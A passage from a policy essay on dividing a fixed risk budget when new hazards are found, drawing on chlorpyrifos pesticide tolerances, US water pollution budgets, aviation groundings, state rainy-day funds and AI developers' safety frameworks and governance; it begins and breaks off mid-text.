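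EPA's 2020 assessment again found too much exposure. Residues in food were acceptable on their own, but the total was too high once EPA added drinking water contaminated by all the registered uses. Drinking water was already a known source, though its contribution looked larger than it had in 2002. The dispute over brain development was about how much total exposure to allow. Neither issue involved a new hazard of the kind a reserve is meant for.

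In December 2020 EPA proposed a way to fit some uses of chlorpyrifos into the cup. It identified 11 "high-benefit agricultural uses" that were likely to be safe if the others ended and if farmers used the insecticide only in certain states. The list left out corn and cucumbers. It included tart cherries only in Michigan, so cherry growers elsewhere would have to find another insecticide. The proposal combined two of the five rules by favouring crops where the benefit was large and restricting use to places where it added little enough chlorpyrifos to drinking water.

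An equal percentage cut would have worked poorly. Lowering every tolerance by a tenth would have reduced the residue allowed on turnips, but the excess exposure came from water. Cutting every farmer's dose might have reduced runoff, but the weaker spray might not have killed the insects. When an allocation is useful only above a certain size, shrinking all of them a little can do more harm than ending some uses and leaving the others unchanged.

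### Why the 2021 ban failed in court

EPA ran out of time to finish the proposal. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that EPA had been wrong to deny the petition. The court gave the agency a short deadline to revoke the tolerances or modify them to be safe. EPA revoked all the tolerances that August.

EPA reasoned that it had to count every use still registered, including those it intended to end. With all of them counted, total exposure was too high, so no tolerance was safe. Suppose, as an invented example, that the cup holds 100 units and 13 uses each contribute 10. The total is 130, so every use fails if EPA assesses it together with the other 12. But any 10 of them would fit, and there are 286 ways to choose those 10.

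In November 2023 the Eighth Circuit, another appeals court, vacated the ban. The law required EPA to consider "anticipated" exposure, which the court read to include the effects of the agency's own decisions. If EPA was about to revoke the tolerance for corn, it could anticipate that exposure from corn would fall. The court concluded that EPA had been wrong to treat a complete ban as its only real option. It cited an earlier case about another insecticide, carbofuran, in which a court had rejected EPA's decision to revoke every tolerance because the agency had acknowledged that exposure from some of them was safe.

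EPA had also argued that several combinations of crops might meet the standard, and that its general policy was to let manufacturers and the public decide which to keep. The court held that the difficulty of picking "winners and losers" didn't justify EPA ignoring its own safety data, though it didn't reject the policy in all circumstances.

The court was right that a limit on the total doesn't require a regulator to end every use when some would fit within it. EPA's worry was also reasonable, because people remain exposed to the other uses until farmers stop. The ruling made that problem worse for a while, because the court vacated the whole rule and every tolerance came back into force on 28 December 2023, including those for crops EPA had never proposed to keep.

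### Eleven crops, provisionally

Manufacturers made most of the cuts themselves. Starting in 2022, they asked EPA to cancel food uses other than the 11, and EPA approved new labels by the end of September 2024. Farmers could use up certain existing stocks until 30 June 2025. Since then, it has been illegal to use chlorpyrifos on the cancelled crops in the United States.

The 11 crops are alfalfa, apples, asparagus, tart cherries, citrus, cotton, peaches, soybeans, strawberries, sugar beet and wheat. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Chlorpyrifos* lists the states where growers of each crop may use chlorpyrifos. Soybean growers may use it in 27 states, but asparagus growers only in Michigan and strawberry growers only in Oregon. But Oregon is one of several states that have prohibited chlorpyrifos, so the strawberry growers may be unable to use their share of the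 cup.

In December 2024, EPA proposed to revoke chlorpyrifos tolerances for all but 11 uses, which it estimated could reduce the amount applied by 70% (EPA 2024). Foreign growers would lose access too, because food with chlorpyrifos residues could not enter the country without a tolerance. Anyone who wanted to keep a tolerance for imports had to identify specific products that needed it, and EPA would not accept possible future trade as a reason. This prevents importers from holding room in the risk cup that they may never use.

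The environmental law group Earthjustice objected in *EPA Proposes Limited Ban on Chlorpyrifos Pesticide* that EPA did not plan to determine until 2026 whether the 11 uses were safe. EPA's proposal did include a safety determination for them, but it did not use the results of laboratory tests for harm to the developing brain. The agency was still working on a new assessment that would include those results. The 11 uses may have to give up more room if that assessment finds that the risk cup is smaller.

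EPA had planned to issue a revised proposal and then an interim decision on chlorpyrifos in 2026. In September 2025 the old tolerances were still in force while EPA prepared a final rule. The wider review was still under way on 24 July 2026, when 15 members of Congress urged EPA to protect the 11 uses. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Fischbach (2026), they argued that other insecticides cost much more and work less well against pests such as the soybean aphid and the sugarbeet root maggot.

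That is a good reason to choose soybeans over a crop with cheaper alternatives. But under the law, the safety of a tolerance depends on risk alone, so while benefits can help decide which uses to allow, they can't justify letting total exposure exceed the limit.

### Should newcomers wait for incumbents?

All five rules divide a cut among sources that already have allocations. A new factory may also want room, and if the regulator refuses to cut existing allocations, the factory bears the burden of the hazard because it has to stay out.

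Suppose a fourth plant, D, asks for 10 units just after the 8-unit discovery. If the regulator protects the allocations of A, B and C, the known risk is 88 units and the reserve has already fallen to 12. Admitting D would leave only 2 units for unknown hazards, so a cautious regulator would turn D away. If it instead treated all four plants as equals and kept the reserve at 20, they would share 72 units. Each would get 20% less than it held or requested, leaving A with 32, B with 20, C with 12 and D with 8.

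US water law sets strict conditions for new dischargers when a river is already over its pollution limit. Under a federal rule, 40 CFR 122.4(i), regulators may not give a permit to a new discharger that would cause or contribute to a violation of water quality standards. If the polluted water already has a pollution budget, the new discharger must show that enough of it remains for its discharge and that existing dischargers are on schedules designed to bring the water up to standard.

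The Ninth Circuit applied this rule strictly in *Friends of Pinto Creek v. EPA* (2007). The Carlota Copper Company wanted to discharge copper from a planned mine into an Arizona creek that already contained too much of it. EPA issued a permit, and Carlota agreed to offset its pollution by cleaning up part of an inactive mine upstream. The court vacated the permit because existing dischargers were not all on the required schedules, and it held that the offset did not excuse Carlota from that condition. The creek's budget showed how the water could meet its standard if everyone complied, but the court held that this did not establish room for another discharger now.

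Suppose a river receives 110 units of pollution against a limit of 100, and a new mine would add 5 units while cleaning up 8 from an old site. The total would fall to 107, so refusing the permit would leave the river dirtier, at least for the moment. But the river needed those 8 units of cleanup anyway, and the mine would use up 5 of them. Other sources would then have to cut 7 more units to reach the limit, instead of the 2 they would have had to cut if someone had cleaned up the old site without opening a new one. An offset is therefore most attractive where nobody else is likely to pay for the cleanup. Not all courts have been as strict. Earlier in 2007, in a case about the towns of Annandale and Maple Lake, the Minnesota Supreme Court let the state count cuts at another town's sewage plant as an offset for a new plant.

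Incumbents have a fair claim to some protection. A company may take out a 20-year loan to build a plant that is legal only while it holds its allocation. If the regulator could cut that allocation at any time, lenders would charge higher interest, and the company would hesitate to buy safety equipment that takes years to pay for itself. Its workers and customers also make plans around the plant.

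But a plant's opening date is a poor guide to how much good it does or how safe it is. A new plant might make the same product at half the risk and still get no allocation. Protecting existing allocations also encourages companies to claim more than they need. If a plant that needs 25 units gets 30, a 10% cut leaves it with 27, so it doesn't have to reduce anything. When each new hazard is charged to the room left for newcomers, the first companies keep their shares and the whole reduction falls on later ones.

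A regulator can respect existing investments without protecting them forever by giving allocations an end date. EPA, for example, must re-evaluate each pesticide every 15 years. The chlorpyrifos cancellations also gave dealers and farmers months to sell and use existing stocks, which reduced the cost to people who had already bought the product. Such a notice period suits a slow harm better than a hazard that might soon cause a catastrophe.

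### The same rules for AI developers

Suppose A, B and C are AI developers with allocations of 40, 25 and 15 units, and investigators find an 8-unit hazard. An equal percentage cut takes 10% from each developer, wherever the hazard comes from. Under the other four rules, the cuts can depend on whether the hazard comes from one model, from several models interacting, or from a technique that all three developers use.

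| Rule | C's model alone | Models interacting | Shared technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages | All lose 10%, so A and B pay for most of C's hazard | All lose 10% | All lose 10% |
| Whoever causes the hazard | C loses 8 units | Each pays for its part in the interaction | Each pays for the risk the technique adds to its own models |
| Whoever benefited | C, if it got its allocation because tests missed the hazard | Developers that gained most from letting their models interact freely | Developers that saved most by using the technique |
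| Cheapest reduction | Probably C, which can change or withdraw the model | Whoever can block the dangerous exchanges | All three, through one shared replacement |
| Smallest lost benefit | The least valuable uses of any developer's models | The least useful interactions | The uses that gain least from the technique |

If the hazard comes from one model, charging it to the developer's allocation is usually fair and practical, because the developer can retrain the model or restrict access to it. This is less true if C has already published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. C can't recall copies that others have downloaded, so it could make room only by cutting risk from its other models. A regulator might then have to take some of the 8 units from A and B, especially if hospitals or other important users depend on C.

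Interactions make it harder to say who caused the hazard. Suppose it arises only when AI agents from all three developers work together. Removing any one developer's agents would eliminate all 8 units, so by that test each developer caused the whole hazard. Charging each of them for all of it would take 24 units to cover 8.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting. It charges each developer the risk its arrival adds, averaged over every order in which the developers could have entered the market. Here the hazard appears only when the third developer arrives, and each developer arrives last in one-third of the orders. Each therefore gives up 8/3, or about 2.7 units. That is 18% of C's allocation but 7% of A's, so an equal charge takes the largest share of the smallest developer's allocation.

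The method also works when the links are uneven. If 5 of the units came from A's agents dealing with B's, and 3 from B's agents dealing with C's, each pair would split its part equally, so A would give up 2.5 units, B 4 and C 1.5. A regulator would rarely have such exact figures, though, and someone with no allocation, such as the company that runs the marketplace where the agents meet, might have the cheapest remedy.

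When developers share a technique, charging each one for the risk it causes can give the same result as cutting every allocation by an equal percentage. Suppose all three developers use a training method that is found to add 10% to each one's risk. The method adds 4 units at A, 2.5 at B and 1.5 at C, so both rules cut each developer's allocation by the same amount. The results would differ if C used the method less than the others. It may be cheaper still for the three to fund a safer method jointly, since the research needs doing only once.

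A fourth developer that never used the technique should not have to share that cut. If the regulator protected the incumbents' allocations and charged the hazard to the room left for newcomers, it would keep out the one developer whose models don't have the problem.

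## Who decides, and how quickly?

A newly identified hazard calls for three decisions: whether to stop the immediate danger, how new and how large the hazard is, and whether to charge it to the reserve or to existing allocations. Stopping the danger may be urgent, but the decision about the charge can usually wait for months. If regulators and companies settle all three together, a dispute about the charge can delay an emergency measure, and the company whose allocation would be charged may end up judging the size of the hazard. Aviation authorities can stop a danger within days. US water regulators have procedures mainly for revising the reserve and allocations, and AI developers still make most of these decisions themselves.

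### Three separate decisions

Suppose engineers at plant C in the 100-unit example find that a storage tank may leak. They can drain it the same afternoon, but they may need a month of tests to establish that it adds 8 units of risk. The regulator may take even longer to decide whether to charge those units to the reserve or to C's allocation, because plants A and B will want a say.

| Decision | Who has the information | Who has a conflict of interest | How long it can wait |
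|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the danger | The company that runs the source | The same company, which loses income during a stoppage | Hours or days |
| Judge how new and how large the hazard is | The company, and anyone else who has tested the source | The company, which gains from a low estimate, and rivals, which may gain from a high one | Weeks, if the danger has stopped or is small |
| Choose which account pays | The regulator, which sees every allocation | Everyone who holds an allocation | Months, if the known total is within the limit |

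How much a delay matters depends on the risk people bear in the meantime. At 8 units a year, a 60-day argument about payment exposes the public to about a 1.3 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. If the tank instead had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each day, the chance over a week's delay would be 6.8%.

If draining the tank counted as an admission that the hazard should be charged to C, C would have a reason to leave the tank full. A regulator can remove that reason by announcing in advance that an emergency stop doesn't settle who is charged. The opposite mistake is to treat a hazard as dealt with because the reserve can cover it in the accounts, even though the tank is still leaking.

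The Boeing 737 MAX shows that establishing that a danger is over can take much longer than deciding to stop it. After the first crash, the FAA used its risk estimate to decide that the aircraft could keep flying. After the second, on 10 March 2019, the Chinese authority grounded the aircraft on 11 March, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March, all before any investigation was finished. The FAA took another 20 months to establish that the danger was over, and lifted its order in November 2020.

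While tests continue, a regulator can enter a provisional figure in the accounts. If C's engineers think the tank adds between 4 and 12 units, the regulator can charge 12 to the reserve, which falls from 20 to 8, and return 4 if the tank turns out to add only 8. This avoids the main fault of deferring, that the accounts overstate the remaining room. But C has little reason to hurry while the reserve covers the charge, so the regulator could set a date after which the provisional charge moves to C's own allocation.

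### Who may revise a water budget?

Hunter's *Making Changes to an Approved TMDL*, a set of slides from EPA's water office, notes that the Clean Water Act doesn't specify when states must revise a TMDL. More than 73,000 TMDLs were in place when Hunter wrote, and EPA thinks that writing missing ones or carrying out existing ones may do more for water quality than revising old ones. Hunter lists some good reasons to revise, including an existing source that never received an allocation, which is the water-budget equivalent of a newly identified hazard.

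EPA described a procedure in *Considerations for Revising and Withdrawing TMDLs* (2012), a nonbinding draft memo. EPA has since rescinded the memo, according to its *List of OW Rescinded Draft Guidance Documents as of October 1, 2019* (2019). Hunter's slides give much of the same advice, so the memo is still a useful guide to the distinctions that EPA draws.

Under the memo, a state should seek EPA's approval, much as for a new TMDL, if it wants to:

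- change the total load that the water can take, or the method of calculating it
- change the margin of safety
- move room between point sources, such as sewage plants, and diffuse sources, such as farms
- adapt the budget to a water quality standard that the old budget can't meet.

A state doesn't need approval to use reserve capacity for new or increased discharges. It can also move allocations between point sources or between diffuse sources, if each group's total stays the same. EPA recommended that states give it 30 days' notice of these changes. The public should also be able to comment when a state moves allocations between point sources.

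Drawing on the reserve is therefore the easiest response, and cutting one factory's allocation to make room for another is nearly as easy. Raising the limit requires full approval, which is a sensible obstacle. But lowering it requires the same approval, so a state that discovers its limit was too generous faces as much procedure as one that wants to allow more pollution.

In a footnote to the memo, EPA also made the rare suggestion that a reserve in a water budget may be particularly relevant where a pollutant has unknown sources. Its example was PCBs, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. It isn't clear that a state could use such a reserve without approval for a leak that has been adding PCBs to a river for 40 years, because the exemption refers to future growth and to new or increased discharges.

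**Alternative allocations written in advance** can avoid a full reopening. EPA advised states to consider including a second set of allocations in the original TMDL, so that the agency approves both together. Hunter recommends stating the date or events that would put the second set into effect. A state that expects a stricter water standard can also write allocations for both the old standard and the new one.

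This would have suited the Conowingo Dam, because EPA knew in 2010 that the reservoir would fill. If it had approved a second set of allocations then, the states would have known their shares when researchers reported in 2012 that the reservoir was nearly full. Instead, the partners did not start comparing ways to divide the extra load until 2016. The states would still have had to find the money, and an agreement might have been just as hard to reach in 2010, but it would have been in place before the extra load arrived.

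The Oregon Administrative Rules require the state's environmental agency to give public notice and follow the procedure for issuing a TMDL order before it revises a loading capacity or allocations. Each TMDL's management plan must also include a schedule for reviewing monitoring data and revising the budget, and must name the people responsible for monitoring. These requirements make someone responsible for noticing when the figures are wrong, which a system that merely permits revision does not do.

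Public procedure can be very slow. EPA requested comments on draft TMDLs for Bayou de L'Outre in December 2007 and received them by mid-January 2008, but didn't announce the final versions until August 2011. According to EPA's *Clean Water Act Section 303(d)* (2012), the agency withdrew nine of them in May 2012. It had received five letters about the withdrawal, all supportive and all from companies or a water utility. Anyone can speak at a public hearing, but the people with allocations at stake are the most likely to do so.

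Federal law also sets no deadline for revising a TMDL after a water quality standard changes. EPA's *Climate Change Considerations When Prioritizing, Developing and Implementing Total Maximum Daily Loads* (2024) warns that climate change can leave more waters below standard even if pollution stays constant. It suggests only that states could consider this when choosing which TMDLs to revise.

### The powers of an aviation authority

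In aviation, a manufacturer must tell EASA about a possible unsafe condition within 72 hours of identifying it, and US rules generally require a report to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a reportable defect has occurred. The manufacturer then investigates and proposes a correction. The authority can accept the proposal or demand more, and it makes the final decision on the minimum acceptable programme. An airline may do more than the resulting airworthiness directive requires, or do it sooner.

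An authority can ground an aircraft without waiting for the manufacturer's proposal. It also has little need to negotiate over accounts, because EASA's reaction table sets the repair time according to the size of the risk. Airlines and manufacturers may argue about who pays for the work, but that doesn't extend the deadline.

Judging the size of the risk is harder, because the manufacturer has most of the evidence. Boeing apparently never told the FAA about its 2012 simulator test, and EASA's A320 directive relied on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. An authority can ground an aircraft without understanding it, but needs the manufacturer's help to know when the aircraft is safe again.

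Authorities have conflicts of interest too. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, so grounding it meant admitting that the certification might have been wrong. It grounded the plane after its Chinese and European counterparts did, and their decisions made it harder for the FAA to keep waiting. Giving several authorities the power to stop a danger provides some protection when one of them is too close to the product.

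### Who may add an AI risk or change a criterion?

AI developers write their own lists of catastrophic risks and their own criteria for accepting them. They can change either without outside approval, although outsiders increasingly review the results.

Anthropic has the most detailed published procedure. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which it still listed as current on 2 December 2026, the chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

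Adding a risk is easier than changing a threshold. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover at least the threats named in the policy. The staff who draft it can add other threats, and normally only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to approve it. A new hazard could therefore enter the next report without a board vote, but removing a threat from the policy would require one. The board and the Trust must also approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its own contribution to the risk is relatively small because of other developers' models.

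Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. Three of those four revisions changed or clarified a threshold. In July, for example, it specified that its threshold for AI-accelerated research would not be met if AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Revising a TMDL takes far longer. Some speed is justified when the technology changes within months, but the same executives propose the criteria and decide whether the company meets them.

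Those decisions leave a lot of room for judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that a new model had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but said that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". On 10 November it told investors that it had met the current threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document dated the day before had concluded that the newest released model did not meet it.

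Both statements can be true, since one concerns the company's research and the other a single model. The distinction still matters, because the policy requires external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold. Anthropic's announcement is also evidence that a company will sometimes reach an unwelcome conclusion about itself. Anthropic had a legal reason to be candid, since a company can be liable for misleading investors.

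Critics object more to the power to rewrite commitments than to any one judgement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for abandoning many commitments in February 2026, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A member of Anthropic's staff, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. That defence answers the charge of a broken promise better than it answers the worry about safety. A regulator couldn't rely on a total limit if the companies subject to it could raise it.

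Under the April 2025 version of **OpenAI**'s Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or irreversible. The measurability requirement is awkward for newly identified hazards, which people may recognise long before they can measure them. OpenAI has a separate list of research categories for risks that don't yet meet all the conditions.

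On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that the model did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the framework at the same time and put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. A company has a conflict of interest when it applies a criterion while redrafting it and pays for the safeguards that follow, although OpenAI reached the more expensive conclusion here.

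**Google DeepMind** also decides for itself which dangerous capabilities its Frontier Safety Framework covers. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation without needing outside permission.

**The European Union** has gone further in requiring companies to look for risks missing from their lists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). The safety and security chapter requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

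Under the Code, each company still writes its own acceptance criteria. It must explain them and include a safety margin for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. This margin is unlike a reserve in that each company applies it to risks it has already identified. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if they have grounds to think a framework is no longer adequate. They must give the EU's AI Office access to an updated framework within five business days. The office doesn't have to approve the update before it takes effect.

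**The United States** relies on a voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. Until they have one, they can check whether a company follows its own rules, but that doesn't show whether the rules are strict enough.

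### When one developer finds a hazard that affects all of them

Suppose developer A is the first to discover that the training method it shares with B and C adds 8 units of risk, 4 of them from A's own use. If only A stops using the method, the total falls by just those 4 units. A also has to find a replacement, and if its customers move to B and C, the total could fall by even less. The obvious first step is for A to tell B and C, but that doesn't oblige them to act.

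Anthropic gave this kind of problem as the reason for its rewrite in February 2026. If a careful developer paused while others continued, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes three commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If it has or will soon have a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
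- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will delay as needed to match their protections.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these fits the case where A knows about a hazard and its competitors don't. Anthropic may still pause voluntarily, and says it would strongly consider doing so in cases outside the list. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that Anthropic can also use its Risk Reports to warn that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Such a warning could prompt a government to act, but it wouldn't itself remove any of the 8 units.

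Other developers have similar conditions. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind has said that one company's security measures are worth much less if others don't adopt them. Each position is understandable for one company, but if they all follow it, the most permissive developer can raise the target for everyone, even though no one decided that the public should bear more risk.

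Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Signatories to the EU Code must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. A hazard found in a laboratory test may not count as an incident, because it has not yet harmed anyone. Publishing the details immediately could be dangerous if they explained how to defeat a safeguard, so a developer might need to tell a regulator and its competitors in confidence first.

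Someone then needs the power to require everyone to make a correction. EASA's A320 directive bound every operator with the affected computer from the same minute, so no airline had to wonder whether its rivals would keep flying. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Commission would have to ask each provider separately.

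The companies are asking for common rules. OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), and Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic's policy also recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. Large companies may find such rules easier to bear than small ones do, so the details should be examined, but this does not justify leaving a shared hazard to each company's discretion.

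### Developer, regulator, panel or formula?

**The developer** is the best choice for stopping an immediate danger because it knows the system and can switch it off at once. It is a poor choice for judging the size of the hazard, because a lower estimate lets it give up fewer units. It also controls the staff who do the estimating. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Whichever account is right, risk assessors have little independence if the developer can reorganise them at will.

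**A regulator** can see all the allocations, bind every company and answer to the public for its choices. It should therefore have the power to order a developer to stop when it won't do so voluntarily, and the final say on where the hazard is charged. But it depends on the companies for information, and it may cut the allocations of the sources it can reach instead of those that caused the problem. EPA's 2012 memo accepted that if controls on diffuse pollution proved inadequate, a state might increase the allocation for diffuse sources and reduce those for factories and sewage plants. An AI regulator could be similarly tempted to cut the allocations of the few large developers that report to it, even if the hazard came from models that anyone can download.

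**An independent panel** is better placed to judge whether a hazard is new and how large it is. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers are a reasonable model. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose success depends entirely on AI developers continuing to hire them. The Trust approves the reviewers. They see a nearly unredacted report and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days.

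OpenAI began a pilot in November 2026 with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations will evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models under protocols that include dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Few people can assess these hazards, and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to. If a handful of organisations assess every company, they may all miss the same hazard. An auditor hired by the company it assesses also has an incentive to favour that company so that it will be hired again. A regulator could reduce this incentive by choosing the panel and paying it from a levy on all developers. Even then, a panel of engineers has no special authority to decide whether a medicine matters more than a paint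 solvent, so it shouldn't decide whose allocation is charged.

**A pre-agreed formula** can settle that choice quickly and without a hearing, and the parties accept it before they know who will lose. Suppose the regulator and the three developers agree that the reserve will cover the first 10 units of new hazards each year, and that all allocations will shrink in proportion to cover the rest. An 8-unit hazard comes entirely out of the reserve. A 14-unit hazard takes 10 units from the reserve and 4 from the allocations, so A gives up 2 units, B 1.25 and C 0.75.

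But with a formula, developers would argue about the inputs instead. If the 14 units come from C's model, and the panel decides that C had underestimated a known risk, C may have to give up 14 of its 15 units. If the panel calls the hazard new, C gives up 0.75. C would spend heavily to win that argument. A formula can also produce absurd results in unforeseen cases. If a lost safeguard added 80 units, this formula would take 10 from the reserve and 70 of the 80 units that the developers hold. Closing nearly everything might even be right, but a person should have to make that decision.

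It therefore seems best to use the formula only for hazards up to a stated size, perhaps 20 units in this example, and to require the regulator to reopen the allocations for anything larger. The developer would stop the danger within hours, or the regulator would order it to. The panel would have 30 days to classify and measure the hazard, and the accounts would carry a high provisional figure until it finished. If the panel couldn't agree on whether the hazard was new, a default written in advance would have to apply. Charging the hazard to its source would protect the reserve but give developers a reason not to report what they find.

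## How is a reserve protected and refilled?

A reserve needs rules about what people may charge to it and a way to refill it after each draw. Without rules, known sources can use it up before an unknown hazard appears. Studies of US state rainy-day funds found that merely having a fund made little measurable difference in a recession, while funds with binding rules did better. But states and banks can also guard a reserve so closely that they make painful cuts rather than use it. Requiring quick repayment can also leave a reserve unused, because officials who must soon refill it may decide not to draw on it.

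### Four ways to raid a reserve

Suppose the reserve in the 100-unit example holds its original 20 units, and chemical plants A, B and C hold 40, 25 and 15. The plants could try to use the reserve for something other than a newly identified hazard in these ways:

| Raid | Example | Rule that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling a known hazard as new | C's storage tank is on the list of hazards, but C reports its leaking valve as a separate 4-unit discovery | Use a list dated before the discovery, and charge anything an entry covers to the source |
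| Covering an overrun | C runs at 19 units against an allocation of 15 and asks for the other 4 | Leave the overrun on C's account until C removes it |
| Charging growth | B wants a new production line that would add 5 units | Make B use a growth reserve or obtain room from another plant |
| Underestimating a hazard | C's engineers put an 8-unit hazard at 3 units | Charge the top of the plausible range, measure again, and correct the charge |

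If the list has an entry for the whole tank, C's allocation already covers the valve, so charging the valve to the reserve would give C the same allowance twice.

Large government projects have a similar problem with money. The US Department of Energy's *Establishment and Usage of Management Reserve* (2024) covers projects that use earned value management, a method that compares the budgeted value of completed work with its actual cost. Contractors keep a management reserve for unforeseen work within the project's agreed scope, but they may not use it to hide poor performance. In one of the department's examples, a task budgeted at $200,000 runs $50,000 over because of inefficient work, and the contractor has to report the overrun instead of covering it from the reserve.

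Whether the reserve can be used for a cost depends more on the cause than the size. It can fund the redesign of a foundation after a crew finds unexpected ground conditions, but not the repair of a component that fails inspection because of poor workmanship. The department's main concern is accurate information, since a manager who sees every task on budget has no warning that a team is struggling. Similarly, if a risk regulator gives C another 4 units, C's accounts will look healthy and nobody will ask why its safety equipment isn't working.

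The department lets contractors use management reserve when a risk already on the project's register materialises. A project budget may contain no money for such a risk until then, but the rule would be wrong for a risk budget, where a known source already has an allocation for the harm it might cause.

Growth is harder to separate from discovery. The department doesn't let contractors charge the reserve for extra features that a customer requests, because new scope needs a contract change and its own budget. But work required by a new safety regulation can sometimes be charged to the reserve, depending on whether it counts as part of the original project. For a risk budget, a useful test is whether the risk would exist if the company had changed nothing. The risk from C's leaking tank meets this test because the tank was leaking before anyone noticed, but the risk from B's new production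 line doesn't, even if B calls it an unforeseen result of modernising the plant.

Underestimating a hazard causes harm later, as deferring one does. If the regulator charges 3 units for C's 8-unit hazard, the accounts show 17 units in reserve when only 12 are free. Aviation's rule against averaging a defect over aircraft that don't have it prevents one kind of underestimate. If C withheld evidence, the regulator could also move the 5-unit difference to C's own allocation when it corrects the charge.

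A company can also make a hazard look smaller by splitting it. If the reserve covers the first 10 units of new hazards each year, a company with a 14-unit hazard could report 7 units in December and 7 in January, and the reserve would cover all 14. The regulator can prevent this by treating hazards with a common cause as one hazard, dated from the first report.

The Department of Energy also requires contractors to document every use of the reserve and forbids a negative balance. A risk budget needs both rules. If a 15-unit hazard were discovered when the reserve held 12 units, a regulator could balance the accounts by recording a reserve of −3, but people would still bear 103 units of risk.

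The department lets the contractor's project manager control the reserve and decide its size. That arrangement would be dangerous where several companies share a reserve. If C could draw on it freely, C would get all of the extra room, while everyone near the three plants would lose protection. The person who approves a draw should therefore have no allocation to protect.

### What state rainy-day funds achieved

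Most US states keep a rainy-day fund to replace tax revenue lost in a recession. Legislators can spend it for other purposes, much as companies might with a risk reserve. According to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *When to Use State Rainy Day Funds* (2017), 22 states withdrew money at least once between fiscal years 2003 and 2007, when state tax revenue was growing by more than 7% a year on average. New Jersey took $75 million from its fund in 2007, then emptied it during the recession that followed.

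Massachusetts rebuilt its fund to $1.7 billion after that recession, but withdrew money in 2013 and 2014 even though revenue was growing. By 2016 the fund was down to $1.1 billion. State law let legislators use it whenever there was a budget deficit, whatever the cause. A deficit is a poor condition for allowing withdrawals, because legislators can create one by cutting taxes or raising spending. In a risk budget, a gap between the known total and the allocations would be an equally poor condition for drawing on the reserve, because any source can create a gap by exceeding its share.

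Sobel and Holcombe (1996) tested whether the funds helped states cope with the 1990–91 recession. According to *State Fiscal Crises* (Mitchell and Stansel, 2015), Sobel and Holcombe measured each state's fiscal stress by adding how far spending growth fell below its average to how much the state chose to raise taxes and other revenue. A state with ample savings should have little need to slow its spending or raise revenue.

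Mitchell and Stansel use a version of this measure. In their example, California would have been expected to spend $3,032.67 per person from its general fund in 2009, based on the previous five years. It spent $2,500.74, or $531.93 less, and raised taxes by $69.35 per person, so its fiscal stress was $601.28 per person.

Sobel and Holcombe found no significant link between having a fund and suffering less stress, but states whose funds had a mandatory deposit rule did suffer less. *Essays on the Political Economy of State Government Saving* (Wagner, 1999) reports Sobel and Holcombe's estimate that only Kansas and Hawaii had saved enough to keep spending on trend through the recession without raising taxes. Alaska and Connecticut had less than 20% of what they needed.

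Later work mostly supports the finding about rules:

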